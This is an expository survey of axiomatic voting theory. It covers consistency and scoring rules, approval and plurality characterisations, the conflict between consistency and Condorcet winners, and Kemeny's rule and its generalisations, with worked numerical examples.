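Myerson's axioms do not determine how much a ballot with two names should count compared with a ballot with one. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, compares approval voting with satisfaction approval voting, under which each voter divides one point equally among the alternatives they name. Both rules are neutral, consistent and continuous, but they can elect different alternatives. Suppose two voters name only a and three name b and c. Approval voting elects b and c, with three points each against two for a. Satisfaction approval voting elects a, with 2 points against 1.5 each for b and c. Nathan also considers dividing by the square root of the number of names, and gives a set of ballots on which each of the three methods elects a different alternative.

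In 1978 Fishburn characterised approval voting using an axiom called disjoint equality. It requires that when there are only two voters and their ballots have no alternative in common, the winners are exactly the alternatives on either ballot. Satisfaction approval voting violates this axiom, since the ballots {a} and {b,c} elect only a. Chebotarev and Shamis list Fishburn's axioms as neutrality, consistency and disjoint equality, so continuity is unnecessary.

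1. The ballot {a} elects a alone. Otherwise, by neutrality, it would elect b and c or all three. In both cases c would win from {a}, and likewise from {b}, so by consistency c would win when these two ballots are combined. But disjoint equality says that they elect a and b.
2. A ballot with two names has the same effect as two ballots with one name each. The ballots {a}, {b} and {c} together tie everything, by neutrality, and so do {a,b} and {c}, by disjoint equality. Adding or removing a group that ties everything does not change the result. We can therefore take a profile that contains {a,b}, add {a}, {b} and {c}, and remove {a,b} and {c}. This leaves {a} and {b} in place of {a,b}.
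3. Only ballots with one name remain, apart from ballots that name all three, which change nothing. We remove sets of {a}, {b} and {c} until one alternative, say c, has no ballots left. Each pair of {a} and {b} elects both. If a has some ballots over, these elect a alone, and consistency makes a the winner.

Later authors have varied the axioms used with consistency. All eight characterisations in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022) use consistency and go back to one theorem, in which faithfulness replaces neutrality. Faithfulness means that when there is only one voter, the winners are exactly the alternatives that voter approves. Another version replaces disjoint equality with a form of cancellation, under which all alternatives tie when they have equally many approvals. Fishburn's proof of that version also used neutrality. Leach and Powers credit Alós-Ferrer with showing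 in 2006, by a much simpler argument, that neutrality is not needed. The argument assumes that voters may cast any ballot that leaves out at least one alternative.

Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, make no assumption about ballots. They require a rule to be consistent, to treat all candidates equally and all voters equally, and to prevent any single voter from overriding the rest. The rules that meet these requirements, which they call endorsement rules, include approval voting and plurality.

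### Plurality and antiplurality

When ballots are rankings, one extra condition can also pick out a single rule. Merlin presents two such theorems together, both of which assume anonymity, neutrality, consistency and a weak monotonicity condition, under which a winner that moves up on a ballot still wins.

- Merlin and Naeve characterise plurality by adding bottom invariance: a winner still wins if a voter reorders only the alternatives ranked below it.
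- Barberà and Dutta characterise antiplurality by adding top invariance: a winner still wins if a voter reorders only the alternatives ranked above it.

If six voters cast the six possible rankings of three alternatives, one each, all three alternatives tie. If the voter with the ballot abc changes it to acb, the total of a stays the same, but b and c exchange second and third place on that ballot. Unless those places earn equal points, either b or c overtakes a, although the voter reordered only the alternatives below a. Bottom invariance therefore requires s2 = s3. If the voter instead changes abc to bac, a and b exchange the top two places, and one of them overtakes c unless s1 = s2. Top invariance therefore leads to antiplurality.

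Monotonicity determines the direction of the scores, but the rule under which everything always ties also satisfies all five axioms in each list, so it has to be excluded separately. Neither theorem needs continuity, because a second list of scores used to break ties would have to pass the same test as the first.

If first place scores 1, second place t and third place 0, then bottom invariance gives t = 0, cancellation gives t = 1/2 and top invariance gives t = 1.

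Lepelley proved in 1992 that plurality is the only anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous choice rule that always elects an alternative ranked first on more than half of the ballots. The Borda rule does not always do so. In the example from Young's first proof, with three ballots abc and two ballots bca, a is ranked first on three of the five ballots, but b wins by 7 points to 6.

### Without neutrality

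A scoring rule need not be neutral. Myerson mentions a rule under which voters name one alternative, but a vote for the second alternative counts √2 times as much as a vote for the first, and a vote for the third √3 times as much. This rule is consistent and continuous. But if we drop neutrality, some rules that do not count points also satisfy the remaining axioms.

Myerson's example has four alternatives, a, b, c and d, and three possible votes, which are red, yellow and blue cards. The rule compares the alternatives in pairs, and the winner must not lose to any other:

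- a beats b if there are fewer than twice as many blue cards as red;
- b beats c if there are fewer than twice as many red cards as yellow;
- c beats a if there are fewer than twice as many yellow cards as blue.

With equal numbers of each colour, these comparisons form a cycle. Myerson chooses the comparisons with d so that d beats all the others whenever this happens, and there is always a winner.

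No scoring rule gives the same results. With one red card, two blue cards and ten yellow ones, a and b tie for the win, as they do whenever there are twice as many blue cards as red ones and enough yellow ones. Under a scoring rule, a's points lead over b would therefore have to be a positive multiple of 2·red − blue. Similarly, b's lead over c would be a positive multiple of 2·yellow − red, and c's lead over a would be a positive multiple of 2·blue − yellow. These three leads must add up to zero, but with one card of each colour they would all be positive.

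Consistency, continuity and the condition that each alternative wins alone in some profile thus provide weights for comparing two alternatives at a time. Neutrality allows the weights for different pairs to be written as differences between scores. In Myerson's proof, it does so by ensuring that any set of alternatives is the exact choice set of some profile, unless the rule always ties everything. The example with coloured cards lacks this property, because a, b and c never win together.

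### A vote as an average

Zwicker (2008), in *Consistency without neutrality in voting rules*, studies what is left of the theorems of Smith and Young without neutrality. The setting is wide enough to include Kemeny's rule, approval voting and some systems of grading. A rule in it may give points to every possible outcome on every ballot, whether the outcomes are candidates or whole rankings, and choose the outcome with the most points. (Zwicker calls these generalised scoring rules, a name that now usually refers to a larger family.)

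Zwicker shows that these are exactly the "mean proximity rules". Such a rule represents each ballot and outcome as a point in space, averages the ballots' points, and chooses the outcome whose point is nearest to that average.

To turn points into distances, give each alternative its own axis. Place the alternative a at (1,0,0), b at (0,1,0) and c at (0,0,1), and place each ballot at its list of scores, so that under the Borda rule abc is at (2,1,0). If the average ballot is at (x,y,z), its squared distance from a is

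(1 − x)² + y² + z² = 1 − 2x + (x² + y² + z²).

The last bracket is the same for b and c, so the nearest alternative is the one with the highest average score. In the town of eleven voters, the average ballot is (10/11, 12/11, 1), so b is nearest.

For the other direction, *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting* (Lahaie and Shah, 2014) cites Zwicker's result that the outcome nearest to the average of the ballots is also the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the individual ballots. Each ballot can therefore give each outcome points equal to minus the squared distance between them.

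Kemeny's rule and the Borda rule can be compared directly in this geometry. Each ranking of a, b and c is a point with three coordinates, one each for a against b, b against c and c against a. A coordinate is 1 if the ranking puts the first candidate of the pair above the second, and −1 otherwise, so abc is at (1,1,−1). The six rankings occupy six corners of a cube, and the two cycles occupy the other two. The squared distance between two corners is four times the number of pairs on which they disagree, so Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking nearest to the average ballot.

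Viewed along the line that joins its two empty corners, the cube appears as a regular hexagon with the six rankings at its corners, which is how Lahaie and Shah draw the Borda rule. This projection removes the cyclic part of the margins, and the corner of the hexagon nearest the average is the Borda ranking. With three ballots abc and two bca, the average is at (1/5, 1, −1/5), which is nearest to abc in the cube but to bac in the hexagon.

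Cervone, Dai and colleagues (2012), in *Voting with rubber bands, weights, and strings*, describe a mechanical version in which each voter pulls with an ideal rubber band and the bands settle at the average. A voter far from the consensus pulls harder because their band is more stretched. Zwicker points out in *The Role of the Mean and of the Median in Social Choice* that if voters could choose any point, the last voter could put the average anywhere. A fixed list of ballots limits how far one voter can pull.

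Zwicker's own answer to the question about neutrality uses connectedness, a strong form of continuity that implies a discrete version of the intermediate value theorem. The rules that are both consistent and connected are the "rational mean neat" rules, which are closely related to the mean proximity rules. Dropping neutrality therefore weakens the link between consistency and averaging less than it weakens the link between consistency and scoring in the strict sense.

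### Committees

When voters elect a committee of fixed size, a committee's position on a ballot is the set of ranks its members hold. A committee scoring rule gives points for each position and compares committees by their total points. Suppose two voters cast the ballot abcd and one casts dcba, with two seats to fill. One rule adds up the Borda points of all members and chooses a and b. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the Borda points of each voter's highest-ranked member. It chooses a and d, which gives every voter their favourite and scores 9 points, against 7 for a and b.

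Skowron and colleagues prove that committee scoring rules are the only rules for ranking committees that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, consistency, continuity and committee dominance. Only committee dominance is new. It requires society to rank one committee at least as high as another if every voter can pair their members so that the first committee's member is at least as high in each pair. On the ballot abcd, for instance, {a,c} dominates {b,d}, but neither {a,d} nor {b,c} dominates the other. Skowron and colleagues include the axiom because their definition of a committee scoring rule already forbids giving more points to a dominated position.

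The proof needed new methods, though, because neutrality is less useful for committees. Renaming candidates can turn any pair of candidates into any other pair, but it cannot turn two committees that share a member into two that share none. Skowron and colleagues therefore begin with "decision rules", which compare committees two at a time and may produce cycles. They prove that the anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous decision rules are those that give points to each pair of positions and add up the points.

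That intermediate theorem covers majority rule between single candidates, where each ballot gives 1 point to the higher candidate of a pair. If a majority prefers a to b in each of two groups, a majority of the combined group does too. Condorcet's comparisons are therefore compatible with the pairwise form of consistency, provided they need not form a ranking. Smith's theorem excludes them because it requires transitivity as well as consistency.

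*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) also shows that disjoint equality for two voters no longer singles out approval voting when there are three or more seats. With three seats, suppose each voter gives a committee 0.5 points if they approve one member, 2.5 if they approve two and 3 if they approve all three. If two voters approve disjoint sets with at least three candidates between them, every committee drawn from those sets gets 3 points, either as 3 + 0 or as 2.5 + 0.5, so these committees all tie, as they do under approval voting. But if three voters approve disjoint sets, a committee with one member from each gets only 1.5 points, while a committee with two members from one set and one from another gets 3. The axiom therefore has to cover more than two voters to exclude this rule.

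### Ballots that leave comparisons out

A voter may prefer a to b and have no view on how c compares with either, in which case the ballot is a partial order. *Voting with Partial Orders* shows that anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity still characterise the rules that give points by position. The proof takes the scores from Myerson's theorem and then shows that two alternatives in corresponding places on ballots of the same shape can always have the same score.

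This leaves more choices than before, because ballots of different shapes can have unrelated scores. Plurality alone has several extensions. One gives a point to every alternative that has nothing above it, so a and c both win if the only ballot is "a above b, c not compared". Another gives each such alternative as many points as there are alternatives below it, so only a wins. Both rules are the same as plurality on complete rankings.

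Two further axioms determine a class of such extensions. First, when there is only one voter, the winners must be among the alternatives that have nothing above them on that voter's ballot. Second, if x loses, adding voters who all place something above x must not make x a winner. This rules out points for second place, since otherwise enough second places could turn a loser into a winner. When all ballots are complete, the two axioms and the original four give a new characterisation of ordinary plurality.

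### Ranking individuals from coalitions

Scores can also depend on what else is in a ranking, and then consistency may fail. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, study how to rank individuals from a ranking of the groups they belong to. One of their examples ranks researchers by their papers, where each paper's authors form a coalition and the journals form classes from best to worst.

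Two obvious ways to adapt Borda's points are to give a paper one point for each class below it, or one point for each paper below it. The two methods agree when every class contains one paper, but they can differ when a class contains several. An individual's total is the sum of the points for all their papers. Suzuki and colleagues give an example that we can read as the single-author papers of three researchers, x, y and z, over two years.

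| Journal | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | z | x, z |
| Second | y | z | y, z |
| Third | y | z | y, z |
| Worst | z | z, z | z, z, z |
| Points for x and y, counting papers below | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 7 and 8 |
| Points for x and y, counting classes below | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

When papers count, x and y tie in each year, but y is ahead over the two years combined. This violates even the weak form of consistency that Suzuki and colleagues use, which applies only to merging two rankings class by class when they have the same number of classes. The second year's papers change the scores of the first year's papers. The paper in the best journal goes from 3 points to 7, while the two papers by y go from a total of 3 to 8.

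When points depend on classes, a place in the second-best journal is worth two points however many papers appear below it, and the combined total is the sum of the totals for the two years. Suzuki and colleagues examine two further versions of the Borda rule, and both also violate consistency.

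## The conflict between consistency and the Condorcet winner

No anonymous and neutral choice rule can be consistent and also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. An example with nine voters, divided into a group of three and a group of six, is enough to show this.

| | Three voters | Six voters | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | abc, abc, bac | acb, cba, bac, two of each | |
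| a against b | 2–1 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| a against c | 3–0 | 4–2 | 7–2 |
| b against c | 3–0 | 2–4 | 5–4 |
| Condorcet winner | a | none | **b** |
| Borda totals for a, b, c | 5, 4, 0 | 6, 6, 6 | **11**, 10, 6 |

Among the three voters, a beats both rivals, so the Condorcet criterion requires a to win alone. The other six ballots form a symmetric cycle, so an anonymous and neutral rule ties all three alternatives. Since a is the only winner common to both groups, consistency requires a to be the only winner among all nine voters. But b beats both a and c by five votes to four in the combined group, so the Condorcet criterion requires b to win instead.

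The Borda rule elects a. Under any scoring rule, the six voters give every alternative the same number of points, so the other three decide the election. In majority comparisons, however, the six prefer b to a by four votes to two, which overturns the one-vote lead that a has among the other three.

Brandt and colleagues credit this proof to Keyvan Kardel and show that it works without anonymity or neutrality. At least one alternative must win among the six voters. If a wins, we add the three voters above. If b wins, we add bca, bca and cba, and c becomes the Condorcet winner of the union. If c wins, we add cab, cab and acb, and a becomes the Condorcet winner. Either half of the consistency axiom is enough for the contradiction, since the shared winner loses in the union and another alternative wins.

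The proof also appears in Zwicker's *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (2016), which notes that it extends easily to more alternatives if the rule satisfies the Pareto principle. The extra alternatives go at the bottom of every ballot, and the Pareto principle keeps them from winning.

### Young and Levenglick's theorem

Young and Levenglick had already proved a more general result, which does not assume the Pareto principle. They define a Condorcet winner weakly, as an alternative that beats or ties every other, and require the rule to elect exactly these alternatives whenever any exist.

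Suppose that a rule is applied to any group of n voters in which every alternative loses at least one majority comparison. Let x be one of the rule's winners, and let y beat x by a margin of k. A second group has n + k voters who rank x first and y second, and n voters who rank y first and x second. In this group x beats every other alternative, so x wins alone, and consistency makes x the only winner when the two groups are combined. But in the combined group x and y tie, and both beat every other alternative, so the rule should elect both.

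This construction gives no contradiction for a rule that only has to elect outright Condorcet winners, because the union has none. Doubling the first group before adding the second fixes this. Doubling does not change the winners under an anonymous and consistent rule, and y then beats x in the union by k. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, n is 3 and k is 1. The doubled group then has six voters and the added group has seven, giving the 13-voter version that later authors quote.

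Young and Levenglick also write that a rule of their kind is consistent as long as every group in question has a weak Condorcet winner. This is true of outright Condorcet winners, since an alternative that beats all others in two groups also beats them in the union. It is false when there are ties. If one group has the ballots acb and cba, its weak winners are a and c. If a second group has the ballots abc and bac, its weak winners are a and b. Consistency would elect a alone in the union, because a is the only winner the groups share. But b ties with both a and c in the union, so b is a weak winner too. The weak condition therefore conflicts with consistency even where there is no majority cycle.

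### The smallest electorates

In a lecture in June 2022, Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters for which the conflict arises. Brandt and colleagues found this number for three candidates, and it depends on what else one assumes.

| Conditions besides electing the Condorcet winner | Fewest voters | How the result was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared winners remain winners | 9 | Kardel's proof, by hand |
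| Full consistency | 8 | computer search, with no readable proof |
| Full consistency and anonymity | 8 | computer search, then a readable proof |
| Full consistency, anonymity and neutrality | 5 | computer search, then a readable proof |

The computer search used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Each unknown is whether a given candidate wins in a given profile, and the conditions are the instances of the axioms. For eight voters without anonymity, the solver found that no assignment satisfies all the conditions. The shortest explanations that Brandt and colleagues could extract involve hundreds or thousands of profiles.

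The proof for five voters takes two steps.

1. The pair abc and bac elects a and b. If c won there, adding a voter with the ballot cab, who elects c, would make c a winner among the three. But a beats both rivals by two votes to one. So c loses in the pair, and since a and b are interchangeable, both win.
2. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a three-way tie. Adding them to the pair should therefore leave a and b as the winners. But among the five voters, a beats each rival by three votes to two.

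In this five-voter profile, a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place. Every scoring rule therefore gives them equal totals, and a second or third list of scores cannot break the tie. Florian Grundbacher noticed that the profile shows directly that no scoring rule, simple or composite, always elects the Condorcet winner alone.

Condorcet knew of a similar conflict in 1785, long before anyone stated the consistency axiom. In an example with 81 voters, a beats b by 41 votes to 40 and also beats c. But 39 voters rank b first and 31 rank a first, while 11 voters rank each of them last, so any rule that gives more points for first place than for second puts b ahead of a.

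Without neutrality, the proof needs eight voters. One of the alternatives must win on the ballots abc, bca and cab, and we can call it a. Consider two further groups of four:

- Q, with the ballots abc, acb, cab and cab;
- R, with the ballots acb, acb, bca and cab.

If a won in Q or in R, then a would still win after we added the cycle. But in both cases c beats each rival by four votes to three among the resulting seven voters. If b won in Q or in R, then b would still win after we added one voter with the ballot bac, but a beats both rivals among those five voters. So Q and R each elect c alone, and all eight voters together must elect c alone.

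The same eight ballots can also be divided into the cycle and a group of five, made up of three acb ballots and two cab ballots, in which a is the Condorcet winner. Since a wins in both parts, a must win among all eight, which contradicts the previous result. Anonymity lets us regroup the ballots without tracking who cast them.

Brandt and colleagues show that none of these numbers can be lower by giving rules that avoid the conflict in smaller electorates. One is Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winners otherwise. It is anonymous, neutral and consistent for up to four voters.

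For the larger numbers they constructed an artificial rule with an integer program. It elects a maximin winner and breaks ties with points that depend on the candidates' names. For instance, the ballot acb gives 10 points to a and 7 to c, and the points from the ballot abc vary with the size of the electorate. A computer check confirmed that the rule is consistent for up to seven voters and that shared winners remain winners for up to eight. The rule is anonymous but not neutral, as the five-voter proof requires.

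### Kemeny's rule

All these proofs concern choice rules, which output a set of winners. If a rule instead outputs a set of rankings, and consistency applies only when the sets for two groups of voters have a whole ranking in common, the contradiction no longer arises.

The main example is Kemeny's rule, which returns the rankings that disagree least with the ballots. A ranking and a ballot disagree once for each pair of alternatives they put in opposite orders. The total numbers of disagreements for the nine voters are as follows.

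| Ranking | Three voters | Six voters | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | **1** | 10 | 11 |
| acb | 4 | **8** | 12 |
| bac | 2 | **8** | **10** |
| bca | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| cab | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| cba | 8 | **8** | 16 |

Kemeny's rule returns abc for the three voters, and acb, bac and cba for the six. These sets have no ranking in common, so consistency doesn't constrain the result for all nine voters together. For the nine, the rule returns bac, which ranks the Condorcet winner b first.

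Like scoring rules, the rule is consistent because its totals add up across groups, as the last column shows. It also always ranks a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed the Condorcet winner lower, moving it to the top would change only its comparisons with the alternatives it passed. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner in each of those comparisons, so the total would fall. By the same reasoning, if every member of a set of alternatives beats every alternative outside it, the whole set comes first. Truchon introduced this stronger property, and *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) studies related conditions for social rankings that may contain ties.

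The choice rule that elects the top alternatives of Kemeny's rankings is still inconsistent. In the table, a wins among the three voters and is one of three possible winners among the six, yet b wins in the union. The rule can violate consistency with only four voters. One voter with the ballot acb elects a, and three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab make any alternative a possible winner. Consistency requires a to be the only winner in the union, but Kemeny's rule returns abc, acb and cab, with five disagreements each, so both a and c can come first.

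(A rule can also return a lottery over the alternatives. Lederer mentions maximal lotteries, a rule that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig characterised in 2016 with similar axioms. In the nine-voter example this rule elects a for certain among the three voters and gives each alternative an equal chance among the six, so the two groups do not share a lottery.)

### What singles out Kemeny's rule

John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959, although Chebotarev and Shamis report Young's finding that Condorcet had vaguely suggested it earlier. Kemeny used axioms to derive the measure of disagreement between two rankings, but left open how to combine the disagreements. Minimising their sum gives a median ranking, while minimising the sum of their squares gives a mean ranking.

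The median ranking minimises the total number of disagreements with the ballots, while the mean ranking minimises the sum of the squares of each ballot's disagreements, and the two can differ. In the five-voter example from Young's proof, three ballots are abc and two are bca. The ranking abc has 4 disagreements and bac has 5, so the median is abc. The sum of squares is 8 for abc and 5 for bac, so the mean is bac, the Borda ranking. Only the median puts the Condorcet winner, a, first. Young and Levenglick consider this an excellent reason to prefer the median, which is now called "Kemeny's rule".

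They prove that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral and consistent rule for sets of rankings that meets the following Condorcet condition:

- If a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking places y immediately above x.
- If x and y are level and stand next to each other in a winning ranking, swapping them gives another winning ranking.

Lederer notes that later authors often replace this condition with the weaker one that a Condorcet winner must come first. *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* is Lederer's most prominent example. The theorem is false with the weaker condition. A counterexample is Kemeny's rule with ties broken by the sum of squared disagreements. This rule is neutral, consistent for the same reason as a composite scoring rule, and puts Condorcet winners first. But on the ballots abc, acb, bca and cab, it returns only abc and cab. Since b and c tie head to head, the second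 part of the original condition would require acb as well.

The proof for three alternatives resembles Young's proof for the Borda rule.

1. If every margin is zero, the second part of the condition makes all six rankings win. As in Young's proof, it follows that only the margins matter.
2. Suppose that a has a positive margin over b and the other two margins are zero. Then c can stand anywhere, and b cannot stand immediately above a. The winning rankings are therefore the three that place a above b.
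3. The ballots abc, bca and cab form a pure cycle. By neutrality, their winning rankings are either these three orders, the other three, or all six. Suppose that bac were among them. A further voter with the ballot bac returns bac alone, so consistency would make bac the only winner among the four voters. But a is level with both rivals there, so abc and bca must win as well. This leaves only the ballots' own three orders.
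4. Whenever Kemeny's rule returns abc, the margins can be divided into four parts: a over b, b over c, a over c, and the cycle from step 3. Some parts may be zero. By steps 2 and 3, the rule returns the same rankings as Kemeny's rule for each part, and abc is always among them. Consistency then gives the same result for the whole.

For more alternatives, the proof separates the regions of profiles that lead to different rankings, much like the proof that consistent choice rules count points. It represents the rankings as corners of a polytope and first compares only neighbouring corners.

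Young and Levenglick prove a stronger result, because they need the Condorcet condition only for an alternative that ties with every other in pairwise majority votes. Swapping such an alternative with a neighbour in a selected ranking must give another selected ranking. Only three rules satisfy this condition together with neutrality and consistency: Kemeny's rule, its reverse, and the rule that always returns every ranking. These correspond to the Borda rule, its reverse and the complete tie in Young's theorem. Adding faithfulness leaves only Kemeny's rule, just as it leaves only the Borda rule in Young's theorem.

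The condition also shows how the Borda and Kemeny rules differ. On the ballots abc and bca, a ties with both b and c in pairwise comparisons, and both ballots rank b above c. Kemeny's rule returns abc, bac and bca, which place a first, second and third respectively. The Borda rule returns only bac, because a has more points than c and fewer than b.

Kemeny's median and the mean both satisfy consistency and neutrality. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) characterises the mean by these two axioms together with continuity and a proportionality condition. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether society's ranking should follow majorities or reflect each ballot's share of the electorate.

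### Scores for pairs of ranks

Positional scoring rules also satisfy consistency for sets of rankings. Lederer groups them with Kemeny's rule in a family called bivariate scoring rules, in which voters give points to pairs of alternatives.

A voter who ranks x in place i and y in place j gives s(i, j) points to "x above y" and −s(i, j) points to "y above x". When i is the higher place, s(i, j) must not be negative, and it must be positive for at least one pair of places. The score of a social ranking is the sum of the points for all the pairs it contains, and the rankings with the highest score win.

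Kemeny's rule sets s(i, j) = 1 whenever place i is higher than place j. An ordinary scoring rule sets s(i, j) to the score for place i minus the score for place j. The total for "x above y" is then x's points minus y's points, so the best rankings list the alternatives in order of points.

With three alternatives, let a lead of one place count 1 and a lead of two places count w. Kemeny's rule has w = 1 and the Borda rule has w = 2. The nine voters from the beginning of the section give the following totals:

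- 2w − 3 for "a above b";
- 3w − 2 for "b above c";
- 5 for "a above c".

The first total is −1 when w is 1, which gives bac, and 1 when w is 2, which gives abc. The result changes at w = 3/2. Lederer also considers a rule that cubes the distance between two places, which makes w equal to 8 and again gives abc.

### Changing the list of alternatives

To characterise the family, Lederer lets the agenda, the set of alternatives to be ranked, vary. Voters rank all alternatives, and the rule returns rankings of those on the agenda. *Local agenda consistency* requires that if some alternatives stand next to one another in a winning ranking, their order there is also a winning order when only they are on the agenda. Rearranging such a block does not affect any comparison with alternatives outside it, so if another order were better for the block, using it would improve the longer ranking.

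Lederer proves that the bivariate scoring rules are exactly the rules that satisfy this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity, faithfulness and consistency. Faithfulness here requires only that, with one voter and two alternatives on the agenda, the voter's own order is always among the winners and, for some ballot, is the only winner.

Both consistency conditions are necessary. A rule that returns all the Borda rankings and all the Kemeny rankings violates only consistency for combined electorates. Runoff versions of scoring rules satisfy the other five conditions but can violate local agenda consistency.

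A stronger condition, *agenda consistency*, leads to the positional scoring rules. It requires that the winning rankings for a smaller agenda are those for the larger one with the missing alternatives deleted, whether or not the remaining alternatives were adjacent in the ranking. Kemeny's rule violates this on the ballots abc, bca and cab. One winning ranking is abc, which places a above c, but if only a and c are on the agenda, c wins by two votes to one.

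The same three ballots show why the stronger condition forces a rule to count points. If a lead of one place counts 1 and a lead of two places counts w, then "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" each total 2 − w. Unless w is 2, the pairwise results form a cycle, and no ranking of all three alternatives can agree with them. In general, the score for a longer lead must equal the sum of the scores for the steps that make it up, which gives each place a score of its own.

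Adding a different condition to Lederer's main theorem singles out Kemeny's rule. *Independence of infeasible alternatives* requires the result to depend only on how voters rank the alternatives on the agenda. Suppose that only a and b are on the agenda, and that one voter ranks a above b while another ranks b above a in the same two positions, so the result is a tie. If the first voter then moves some alternatives that are not on the agenda between a and b, the result must still be a tie. A wide gap must therefore count the same as a narrow one, which gives every comparison equal weight.

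Kemeny's rule is also the only bivariate scoring rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Within this family, the weaker condition that later authors attributed to Young and Levenglick is enough to single out Kemeny's rule, because the family excludes rules that break ties with a second count.

No bivariate scoring rule satisfies both agenda consistency and independence of infeasible alternatives. Lederer points out that, by Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship satisfies these two conditions and the Pareto principle when there are at least three alternatives. Positional scoring rules avoid dictatorship by using information about alternatives that are not on the agenda, and Kemeny's rule does so by letting the order of two alternatives depend on which others are on the agenda.

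## Arguments for and against requiring consistency

No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can be consistent in its winners, so supporters of such rules need a reason to reject the axiom, and supporters of points need a reason to insist on it. Young's argument extends the Pareto principle from people to groups. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. If a group elects a, it considers a at least as good as every other alternative.
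2. If a group elects a but not d, it considers a better than d.
3. If two groups both consider a at least as good as d, so should their union. If one of them also considers a better than d, so should the union.
4. The union should elect exactly the alternatives that it considers at least as good as all others.

If both groups elect *a*, these premises imply that the union ranks *a* at least as high as every other alternative, and higher than any alternative that at least one group does not elect. The union should therefore elect exactly the winners that the groups share, as the consistency axiom requires.

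Premise 3 is hard to reject when each group is a single person. If one prefers a to d and the other is indifferent, neither has grounds to complain about a. But a large group that elects a may include many people who prefer d. If a and d are the only alternatives and the majority decides, these people are outnumbered in each group and therefore in the union. With a third alternative, the people who prefer d to a can be a majority even in a group that elects a.

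The argument also depends on what it means for a group to consider a at least as good as d. If it means that at least as many members prefer a to d as prefer d to a, premise 3 is true because margins add up. But premise 1 fails when the majorities form a cycle, since every alternative, including the winner, loses to some other. If it means that the voting rule places a at least as high as d, premises 1, 2 and 4 hold by definition, but premise 3 is just the pairwise form of consistency. The argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already think that a group's verdict contains everything its members should contribute to a joint decision.

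### What a tie can hide

A rule applied to the union can use the ballots as well as the two verdicts, and very different ballots can produce the same verdict. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari 1990) gives the example of 15 voters, five each with the ballots abc, bca and cab. Majorities of ten to five prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A group of 12 voters, two for each of the six possible rankings, is instead evenly divided on every pair. An anonymous and neutral rule ties all three alternatives in both groups.

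Consider seven more voters, four with the ballot bac and three with abc. On their own, they prefer b to a by 4 votes to 3, and all prefer b to c. If they join the 12, b beats a by 10 votes to 9. If they join the 15, a beats b by 13 votes to 9 and a beats c by 12 to 10. Consistency requires b to win in both cases, because each of the larger groups produced a complete tie. A supporter of Condorcet would say that the 15 voters expressed a clear preference for a over b, which the tie did not reflect.

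### Should cycles cancel?

The reply associated with Saari and Zwicker is that a symmetric cycle should cancel out. Each alternative is ranked first by five of the 15 voters, second by five and last by five. Everyone can agree that these voters alone give no reason to prefer one alternative to another, so it seems odd that adding them should change the winner from b to a.

The way Zwicker splits the margins supports this reply, since even a single ballot has a cyclic part. On the ballot abc, that part favours c over a, although the voter prefers a to c. This makes it look like a by-product of counting in pairs, with no claim to influence the result. (Zwicker's 1991 paper leaves normative conclusions to a later one.)

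Removing the cyclic part, however, makes the ballot abc count twice as much for a over c as for a over b, although the voter has not said that one preference is twice as strong as the other. Someone who thinks every pairwise preference should count equally therefore has no reason to discard the cyclic part. On this view, the symmetry shows only that the 15 voters cannot settle the election by themselves. Their ten-to-five majority for a over b is still evidence about those two alternatives, and it can matter once other voters have broken the deadlock.

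Saari also defends the Borda rule by comparing the results for different sets of candidates. Suppose that six voters have the ballot cab, five have bac and four have abc. Plurality ranks c first, b second and a third, but majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, which gives the reverse order. Borda's points also give the order a, b, c. With three candidates, any other scores that fall from first place to last allow every combination of pairwise results and overall ranking on some profile, whereas the Borda rule excludes some combinations. With more candidates, the Borda rule still allows fewer such conflicts than any other system of points. This is a reason to choose Borda's points over others, but it doesn't show that a rule has to count points, since these results compare only systems of points with each other and not with rules based on majority comparisons.

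### Votes as evidence of a correct answer

One argument for consistency applies when voters are trying to identify the best alternative, and it does not require treating groups as people. Suppose that when x is best, each voter independently casts ballot v with positive probability p(v|x).

1. The likelihood of x, meaning the probability of the observed ballots if x is best, is the product of p(v|x) over all the ballots.
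2. The likelihood of x for two disjoint groups together is therefore its likelihood for the first group times its likelihood for the second.
3. If a has the highest likelihood in both groups, it has the highest in the union, and any alternative with a lower likelihood than a in either group has a lower one in the union.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each ballot gives x a score of log p(v|x). Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, study the version in which the unknown is a correct ranking. They prove that a neutral rule returns the most likely rankings under some such model exactly when it gives each possible ranking points from each ballot and returns the rankings with the highest total. They convert points into probabilities by making the probability of a ballot proportional to 2 to the power of the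 points it gives the correct ranking. Copeland's rule, maximin and two other well-known methods are not maximum-likelihood rules under any such model, because they violate consistency even when they return rankings.

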